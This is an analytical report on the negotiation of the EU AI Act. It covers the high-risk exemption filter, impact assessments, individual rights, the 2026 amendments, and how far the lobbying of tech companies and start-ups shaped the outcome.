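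A provider that thought its system harmless had to send the national authority a reasoned notification, and the authority had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and sold it before that deadline risked a fine. In practice, silence from the authority counted as consent. The authorities would have needed enough staff to read every notification, but a public official would at least have received the provider's claim and reasons.

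The Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023 describes a compromise the presidency proposed that month. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt its own system if the system met one of three criteria. The provider would have to document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities would no longer review claims in advance, but they could make random checks. According to the presidency, the remaining disagreement was that Parliament wanted looser criteria to give providers more freedom. This is the Council's account, but it is consistent with Amendment 234, and it doesn't fit the usual picture of Parliament as always wanting stricter rules.

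On 2 and 3 October the politicians failed to agree. Parliament's own legal service then criticised the exemptions in an informal non-paper of 13 October. The press called it a legal opinion, but Parliament told Alexander Schmalenberger, who had requested the document, that no formal opinion existed (Schmalenberger (2023), in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*). The non-paper's informal status gave the negotiators more room to ignore it. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that the leading members revised the proposal but kept the filter. BCSDN, a network of civil society groups, reported that more than 115 organisations urged members to restore the Commission's wording, arguing that companies profit from understating their systems' risks.

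Negotiators agreed on the mechanism on 24 October. The result is Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The first half of that test comes from Parliament and the second half resembles the Council's. A system passes if it meets any one of four conditions:

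- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. A school could use such a tool to check whether a teacher's marks deviate from their usual pattern.
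- It prepares an assessment, for instance by translating the documents.

However, a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. The ten-person firm's CV-ranking tool evaluates applicants, so it can't use the filter, but a tool that only deletes duplicate applications can.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Article 6, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
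| Default for a listed use | High-risk only if the risk is significant | High-risk unless a condition applies |
| Who decides | Provider, subject to the authority's objection | Provider |
| What the provider does first | Sends the authority its reasons | Writes down its reasons and registers the system |
| Who sees the reasons | The authority, always | The authority, if it asks |
| Fine for a wrong classification | If the provider sells before the deadline for objections | If the provider did it to avoid the requirements |

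The final filter is a mixed result for Parliament. Its default is stricter than the one Parliament proposed, and the profiling rule closes the most dangerous gap, but the requirement for advance notice was dropped, which weakened the safeguard Parliament wanted around the exemption. The filter itself was not a Parliament win, because the Council's mandate also contained an exemption.

The conditions are still open to dispute, especially the word "preparatory". A summary of an asylum seeker's file prepares an official's decision, but a bad summary can determine it. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026 address part of the problem. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement alone can't take a system off the high-risk list under the draft, but the nature of that involvement may help a provider argue that one of the conditions applies.

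### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, who usually don't know where a customer will use their system or on whom. Parliament's Article 29a would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights before first use, and to give the national supervisory authority and representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond. Deployers that found no way to reduce the risks could not have used the system.

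The Council's text had no such article. But in November the presidency told the ambassadors that it was "absolutely necessary" to accept some form of assessment to get an agreement with Parliament on the whole text. It proposed a version that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with", limited to public bodies and private companies that provide services of general interest. The six-week consultation could become a simple notification of the results.

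The final article, now Article 27, follows this offer but also requires an assessment from banks that score people's credit and insurers that price life and health insurance. This requirement appears in the January note but not in the November offer, so Parliament probably secured it in December.

Article 27 requires a deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it may affect, which harms are likely, who will supervise it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer must then send the results to the authority on a standard form. The final text no longer includes the duty to consult or the duty to abandon a project with unmanageable risks, and the assessment requirement has been called "diluted".

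The difference is large for a job applicant. A city council that uses the CV-ranking tool has to do a fundamental rights impact assessment, while a private retailer with 50,000 employees can use the same tool without one, even though it makes far more hiring decisions. Data protection law already requires many companies to assess risky uses of personal data, and the Act lets deployers reuse that work, which is the usual defence of this difference. But a company normally keeps its data protection assessment to itself and has to send it to the authority only if high risks remain.

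### Principles, complaints and explanations

Parliament's Article 4a required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles for all AI systems, not just high-risk ones: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. But it greatly weakened this requirement by adding that, for systems in general, the principles would apply through other rules "without creating new obligations".

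In the November table, the presidency copied Parliament's article on principles unchanged into its column for compromise proposals. This suggests that the Council might have accepted the article, though staff may also have left the text there as a placeholder. The final Act has no such article. A recital mentions similar principles but doesn't impose them, so the article counts as dropped. Parliament lost little in practice, because a regulator would have struggled to fine anyone for insufficient best efforts. The main loss is probably that courts and standards bodies have a weaker basis for interpreting the rest of the law.

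Parliament did somewhat better on individual rights. Both mandates already included a right to complain to an authority. Parliament also wanted an explicit right to go to court. According to the October note, the governments considered this unnecessary because national law already provided it, and the right was dropped. People can still sue under general law, but they can't rely on an article in the Act if an authority ignores their complaint.

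Only Parliament proposed the right to an explanation, which survived as Article 86. If a company or authority relies on the output of a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A rejected applicant could learn, for example, that the retailer interviewed only the top 50 candidates on the tool's list. Parliament would also have entitled the applicant to the related input data, which might have revealed a mistake in how the tool read the CV. The final text omits this, so the right is slightly weaker than Parliament proposed.

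### Did Parliament trade policing for rules on models?

The popular explanation that Parliament gave way on policing to protect its rules on foundation models does not appear to have a direct source. It is attractive because Parliament did much better on models than on police powers, and the same people negotiated both subjects in the same session. The closest source is Agence Europe's judgement that Parliament's approach prevailed on models while the Council had the upper hand on the final Friday, but this describes who won each subject and does not report a bargain.

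The order of the December talks could have led Parliament to accept more police exceptions than it had planned. Negotiators had provisionally settled the rules on models before they turned to the bans, but nothing in a trilogue is final until everything is agreed. France still opposed the rules on models, so Parliament's team had reason to fear that a collapse on Friday would undo what it had gained on Thursday.

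The Council's papers, however, suggest that models and policing were negotiated separately. The October note listed them as separate topics, each with its own compromise. In November the presidency linked the impact assessment to the bans and the police exceptions, but not to the rules on models. The trades described in its January note are also within the policing chapter. The Council got its police exceptions in return for supervision by data protection authorities, and urgent use without a conformity assessment or a judge's approval in return for control by the Commission. The two sides seem to have reached a separate compromise on models, since the January note describes the threshold of 10^25 operations as higher than Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the Council's 10^26.

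The timing also fits the theory poorly. According to the January note, the ambassadors had already accepted the final list of bans in their revised mandate, before the last session began. The Council therefore conceded little on Friday beyond what it had been prepared to concede a week earlier. The negotiators still needed about 15 hours that day, and Parliament won some details, including race in the ban on biometric sorting. Such long talks would be hard to explain if Parliament had already traded the subject away.

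Policing is a core task of national governments, and few of them wanted to limit it. Parliament was also less united here than on models, since before the June vote the centre-right EPP had reserved the right to oppose the total ban on live face recognition. These two facts are a simpler explanation for most of the outcome than a trade, and would have produced a similar result without one. Still, a private promise would not appear in the Council's notes, and the fear of losing the whole deal must have weighed on both sides.

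### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI left the 2024 bans in force, and companies have had to comply with them since February 2025. It delayed the high-risk rules, including the filter, which now starts in December 2027 for listed uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. Impact assessments for listed uses are delayed until then too. The right to an explanation probably has no practical effect before then either, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

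The Commission had also wanted to abolish registration for systems that providers exempt through the filter. Parliament and the Council both refused, and Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that providers must still register these systems in the EU database. Since authorities no longer receive advance notice, the database is the only place where journalists, competitors or rejected applicants can discover that a company has declared its own system harmless.

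The one new prohibition, on tools that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, became a priority after users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, created millions of sexual deepfakes within a few days at the start of 2026. The Council acted first, and Parliament's negotiators followed in March (Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*). By April the two sides were discussing only the wording, and the presidency thought the draft reflected the Council's original text well (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament wanted the ban too, but can't claim it as a concession from the Council.

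A separate EU directive already requires member states to punish people who distribute such images if they are likely to cause serious harm. The new ban targets the companies that supply the tools. According to Köver, Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance fears that limiting the ban to images of "identifiable" people could create loopholes in enforcement. For example, a company could argue that an image shows only a body, even though the victim and her friends would recognise it at once.

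## What lobbying records and leaked papers show about influence

The Council's notes record what governments and Parliament offered each other, but leave out the companies lobbying both. Lobby registers and the position papers that companies sent to ministries fill part of that gap. They show that the big technology companies had much better access than anyone else. It is harder to tell whether that access changed the law, because on most points at least one government wanted the same thing as the companies.

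### Meetings and money

Corporate Europe Observatory published the most detailed count of lobby meetings, *Byte by byte*, during the deadlock of November 2023. Parltrack, a project that collects data on Parliament, scraped the 51,846 meetings that members had declared by 12 October 2023, of which 12,924 took place in 2023. *Byte by byte* counts a meeting as one about AI if its title or subject field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. It sorts the lobbyists by type using public information.

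| 2023 | Meetings on AI | With industry and trade associations | With civil society | With academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament, to 12 October | 277 | 185 | About one in ten | Not stated |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 12 | 1 |

Industry accounted for 67% of members' AI meetings in 2023, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. The busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. The rapporteurs presented their plan for general-purpose AI that month, so members may have asked for some of the meetings themselves.

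The Commission's meetings on AI peaked in June and July, right after Parliament's vote. Google had ten with commissioners and their staff in 2023, almost as many as all civil society organisations combined. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that lobbyists saw the Commission as an active participant in the trilogue rather than a neutral mediator. That view would have been accurate, since the Commission proposed the two tiers in October and a much softer text in November.

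These figures have several weaknesses. Members declare their own meetings, some more diligently than others, so part of the rise in industry's share may reflect which members declared theirs. The keyword search would miss a meeting listed as "digital policy" that was really about ChatGPT, and it includes meetings on facial recognition or medical AI that had nothing to do with foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, classified the lobbyists itself, though it published the data so that others can check. Most importantly, the figures measure access rather than influence, since a company can get many meetings and still have its requests rejected.

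The largest gap in the evidence is on lobbying of national governments. France, Germany and Italy caused the crisis in November, but nobody has published a comparable count of meetings in their ministries. Germany's lobby register is not much help for 2023. Aleph Alpha first registered on 17 August 2023, in the middle of the trilogue. According to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), the company gave no spending figure because it had not yet completed a financial year. It also reported that 51 to 60 employees worked on lobbying, which is hardly credible for a start-up and was probably a mistake on the form.

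Spending figures are even harder to interpret because they cover lobbying on every digital law, including the ones on online platforms, and don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act. The digital industry spent €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. By January 2026 the total was €151 million, according to an extract from a later analysis that the Business and Human Rights Centre (2026) published.

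Few people have described what lobbyists said. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who worked on the bill, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to her, said it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". Members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments when she met them in March.

### What the companies asked for in writing

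The position papers are better evidence than the meetings because they contain specific requests. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the trilogue papers through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government, so they show what that government received. The French or German government may have received something different.

OpenAI's paper is older. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, made public. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself. It had four main requests:

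- The Council's exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses should not depend on whether they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted to exempt those that regularly looked for misuse and acted on it.
- Parliament's rapporteurs should drop their high-risk entry on machine-written text and rely on the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.
- Changes that make a system safer should not trigger a new conformity assessment.
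- Minor help in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job advertisement for a person to review, should not count as high-risk.

OpenAI had a good argument for its first request, because the Council's draft would have denied the exemption to companies that studied how people misused their products but not to those that never looked. The ministers still kept the condition when they adopted the general approach three months later.

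OpenAI did better on the other points critics later examined. Parliament dropped the entry on machine-written text, and "they got what they asked for", Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the same of a later exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. However, the entry on machine-written text was Parliament's, and OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council. The centre-right and a think tank had also publicly attacked the entry for their own reasons. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views. A Commission source remembered an earlier meeting, in June 2022, as less useful, saying "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

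Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, dated 11 September 2023, includes a full redraft of Article 28b. Microsoft supported Parliament's category of foundation models and wanted the Council's articles on general-purpose systems deleted. The redraft removed both references to independent experts, the requirements on predictability and interpretability, the duty to make energy use measurable, and the copyright summary. It also replaced the quality management system with record-keeping procedures.

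Parliament wanted providers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Microsoft changed this to "identified" risks, which was one of its smallest edits but could have had the largest effect. Providers would have had no duty to reduce risks they had failed to notice, and so would have had a reason not to look for them. OpenAI had criticised the same incentive a year earlier.

Microsoft argued that few qualified auditors existed and that nobody knew who would count as an independent expert. That was a fair point in 2023, but the company also called expert involvement a "strict and blanket requirement", when Parliament had mentioned experts only as an example. It also argued that a public summary would discourage companies from using the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining.

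Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the companies also wanted to exempt chatbots from the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Microsoft's paper doesn't support this. The company asked lawmakers to exclude text from the deepfake labelling rules, but it kept the separate duty to disclose chatbots, which it called the more appropriate tool for text.

Corporate Europe Observatory's account of Google's position on the tiers has a similar problem. The group says Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models, but in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked them to reject the tier for general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning products with very many users. Google did warn against having several tiers, but if lawmakers insisted on one for the most capable models, it wanted them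 to define it by performance.

Google objected mainly to the compute threshold. It pointed out that two models can use the same computing power in training even if only one developer has tested its model for bias and safety. Small models such as Mistral's 7B also performed surprisingly well. Google argued that judging a model by its training compute was like inspecting how a car was built instead of crash-testing it.

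Google was right that compute doesn't measure risk, but legislators mainly needed a practical way to decide which models to examine. Google conceded that the tests it preferred were "not commonly established or defined". It also opposed mandatory outside testing before and after release, and wanted companies to disclose how they tested their models but not what they found. For the most advanced models, it proposed that the Commission write a code of practice with industry and AI experts.

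### Microsoft's update of 13 October

On 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent governments an updated position, asking that the Act focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the press reported the new tiers four days later and concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks.

The Commission had already proposed the tiers to all the negotiators in Strasbourg at the start of October, and Contexte reported on it. In early September, before anyone had tabled a tiered compromise, Google had asked for rules on only "the most capable" models. Microsoft may have had a source in the negotiations, or it may have read the trade press and Google's paper. Either way, it adjusted its position within ten days, which few campaign groups could have done. An anonymous tech expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that Microsoft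 was "just the best lobbying entity in Brussels".

Meta sent governments a 134-page table modelled on the negotiators' four-column document. In the column where the official document has the draft agreement, Meta put "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. Officials who are short of time can copy from such a table, so it could be very influential. Corporate Europe Observatory does not compare the table with the final Act, which would be the obvious way to check its influence.

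The US government also suggested edits in an August 2023 non-paper, Politico reported. One was that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) describes an earlier US attempt to influence the Council's position through a non-paper.

European companies supported many of the same demands. About 150 of them signed the open letter against Parliament's rules. Cédric O initiated the letter with René Obermann, who chaired Airbus's board, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of a venture capital fund.

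Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports that in late September about 15 associations, including groups representing American software companies, asked negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems. The main industry federations of Germany and France opposed the two tiers in writing on 17 November (Table.Media), one day before their governments' non-paper. Ten days later, associations of European and international technology companies objected to a special class of "highly capable" models, in a statement published by BSA (2023).

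### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European start-ups that wanted to build language models to compete with American ones, mattered more than their size would suggest. Mistral raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding and had 18 employees that autumn. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had recently raised $500 million.

Mistral had an unusually good connection to the French government through its adviser Cédric O, a former digital minister whom President Macron is known to listen to. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, O took charge of Mistral's EU relations when the company opened a Brussels office that summer. He also sat on a French government committee on AI with Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and representatives of Google and Meta.

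Mensch argued that the law should regulate uses. In a talk reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he called Mistral's models "middleware", almost a programming language. He extended the comparison in a November statement quoted by Willison (2023), saying that governments ban malware but don't regulate the C language in which people write it.

The comparison works for deliberate misuse but is much weaker for faults that come from training, because a programming language doesn't contain biases about job applicants or information on how to make a poison.

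Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, made a more practical argument in a statement to the German parliament. He wrote that customers were raising future legal requirements in contract negotiations before the Act applied, which added to the company's costs. He also wrote that many European firms had to bear such costs with several orders of magnitude less money than their competitors. His argument doesn't depend on whether models are dangerous, but it also counts against any other rule with a fixed cost, including sensible ones.

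After the deal, both companies sounded fairly content. On 12 December, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise because it thought recent changes were likely to prevent overregulation in some areas. Andrulis later called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", according to MLex's *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. In March 2025, Mensch thought the law had been premature but was "in a workable state", as Bertuzzi (2025) reported.

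Corporate Europe Observatory questions how European these companies were. Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google, and its investors included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and long-standing opponent of EU rules on AI. Aleph Alpha worked with Oracle, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard. These ties weaken the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent, as does the February 2024 deal in which Mistral offered its models to Microsoft's customers in return for computing resources (TIME). However, such ties are common in the industry and don't show that American companies directed the start-ups' lobbying.

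### Requests and results

The table compares the companies' main requests with the 2024 Act.

| Request | Who made it | The 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | They become high-risk only through their use | Granted |
| No mandatory role for independent experts | Microsoft, Google | Outside testing is optional | Granted |
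| No tier for systems "at scale" | Google | No such tier | Granted |
| Social media recommendations should not be high-risk | Microsoft | Not on the high-risk list | Granted |
| Providers should not have to notify an authority before exempting a listed system | Microsoft | They keep their reasons on file but must register the system | Mostly granted |
| Rules only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Risk duties only for these, copyright duties for all | Partly granted |
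| No new duties on energy reporting | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Documentation states known or estimated consumption | Partly granted |
| No compute threshold | Google | 10^25 operations | Refused |
| No summary of copyrighted training data | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Public summary of all training content | Refused |
| Only voluntary marking of AI-generated content | Google | Mandatory marking | Refused |
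| No duty to disclose chatbots | Several companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but not Microsoft | Mandatory disclosure | Refused |
| No rules for models, only for uses | Mistral | Articles 51 to 56 | Refused |

The companies got four of the twelve requests in full, three in part and none of the other five. They did well given the large majority behind Parliament's text, but these results don't support the claim that they wrote the law.

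A granted request doesn't prove influence, though. Parliament had given up the idea of making general-purpose systems high-risk before Microsoft wrote its paper, and the Council had never wanted social media recommendations on the list. Positions moved most during the trilogue on the requests about outside testing and systems at scale. Mandatory external testing and the tier for systems at scale were both in the October plan but gone from the presidency's text of 28 November. In between, Google opposed both in writing, industry associations opposed them in more general terms, and France, Germany and Italy rejected tiers and binding rules altogether. The timing fits corporate influence and pressure from the three governments equally well.

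The companies lost on the summary of training content and the compute test, both of which the presidency had already accepted in October.

Identical wording would be stronger evidence of influence. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* documents a case from an EU law on data centres. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope proposed the same amendments to keep information about individual data centres confidential, and the Commission copied them into the legal text. Nobody has published a similar match for the AI Act's rules on models.

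The definition of a general-purpose model comes closest to showing lobbying influence. Microsoft wanted to define foundation models as models "intended to be adapted and integrated into a variety of downstream applications". Parliament's definition had not mentioned integration. The final one covers models that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications", and excludes models used for research before they go on the market, which also resembles a request by Microsoft. But the Council's 2022 definition had already said that developers could integrate general-purpose systems into other systems. Microsoft also failed to get the words it cared about most, "intended to be", and the final "can be" covers a model regardless of what its maker intended.

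Ideas spread more easily than wording, so their source is harder to trace. According to minutes of a meeting with the Commission in March 2023, Microsoft wanted regulation to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". In November the German digital minister demanded almost exactly that. He could have got the idea from Microsoft, from Mistral, or from the Commission's own 2021 proposal, which was built on the same idea.

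### Other explanations for the result

In its December statement, Corporate Europe Observatory called the three governments' turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". Bareis, on Verfassungsblog, instead attributed it to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, but he cites no meeting or document as evidence. The two explanations differ because American companies and European start-ups wanted slightly different laws.

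Parliament reportedly wanted the top tier to start at 10^24 operations (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024), but the final law set the threshold at 10^25. A legal assessment on Verfassungsblog (2023), published five days after the deal, estimated that only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models had crossed the final threshold, and called the minimum rules for everyone else "extremely weak". The heaviest duties therefore fell on American companies, while Mistral and Aleph Alpha stayed below the threshold for the time being.

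Google and OpenAI would hardly have chosen this outcome, which fits national industrial policy much better than their interests. The same is true of the exemption for open-source models. According to Chun and colleagues, Macron lobbied openly for it with companies such as Mistral in mind. The German open-source group LAION had also lobbied on the Act, and Microsoft had asked for a narrower exemption for models that nobody sells.

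Industrial policy and lobbying are hard to separate in France, since a former minister was Mistral's lobbyist. But the government already wanted a national champion and didn't need much persuading, so Mistral's arguments probably gave officials better reasons for a policy they liked. The American companies benefited from the delay and the weaker text, and their arguments were circulating, but the available papers don't show that the companies influenced the French or German position.

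The Council's general resistance to new duties explains more of the rest of the Act than lobbying does. Parliament lost its ban on unfair contract terms, which would have cost large suppliers money, yet none of the amendments in Microsoft's September paper address that article. Another company may have asked for its removal, but a simpler explanation is that no government had wanted it. Government preferences are also the simpler explanation for the police exceptions, which interior ministries wanted and the published papers of Microsoft and Google don't mention.

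The deadline explains why Parliament and the Council reached a deal, but not which side won a given point. It also encouraged them to leave details to a later code of practice, and lobbying over those details moved to the drafting of the code.

Researchers and campaigners lobbied as well, and the same test has to apply to them. RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks in the Spanish-speaking world, asked for three things in its trilogue paper: a top tier defined at first by a compute threshold, an AI Office to oversee it, and no open-source exemption within it. It got nearly all of this, but it wanted the Office to be an independent body, and the Act placed it inside the Commission. RCG's requests matched what officials already favoured, so its success doesn't show that it was more powerful than Google, which had opposed the compute threshold. Many of Google's and Microsoft's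 requests may also have matched what officials already favoured.

Other groups had mixed results. In *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models*, the Future of Life Institute and the Mozilla Foundation said developers should not be able to escape responsibility by prohibiting high-risk uses in their terms of use. They succeeded for the duties on models, which apply whatever the terms say, but not for the duty to help firms that adapt a finished system. The campaign against the filter in the high-risk rules failed.

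Pressure against the technology companies probably mattered most on copyright, where publishers, record companies and authors have their own lobbyists and centre-right allies such as Axel Voss. Campaigners for fundamental rights had no comparable industry on their side when they argued against the filter.

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that the popularity of ChatGPT surprised EU legislators. Without that popularity, the Act might not have included a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

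### Company wishes in the 2026 amendment

The campaigners repeated their comparison after the Commission proposed amending the EU's digital laws in November 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of Google, Microsoft, Meta and their associations, and claims that the Commission adopted many of those positions. The analysis covers the whole package, including changes to data protection law outside the Digital Omnibus on AI.

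It also reports that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times since the 2024 elections, compared with once in the whole previous term. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies to respond to the allegations, but Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond.

The comparison covers the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and the Council then changed. If they had accepted its plan to abolish registration for systems exempted through the filter, providers would only have had to document their reasons for claiming the exemption and show them to an authority on request, as Microsoft suggested in September 2023. The new fines for uncooperative suppliers are not on any list of industry wishes.

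Companies did get more time, but the standards were also late, which was a practical reason for the delay. In its paper, Microsoft had expected them in early 2025.

European manufacturers lobbied to take regulated products out of most of the Act, the change that Parliament defended hardest. They got it only for machinery. In *Reducing double regulation of AI boosts Europe's competitiveness* (2026), TechSverige names Ericsson and Siemens among the companies that had warned of overregulation, and thanks the Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari for her part in the deal.
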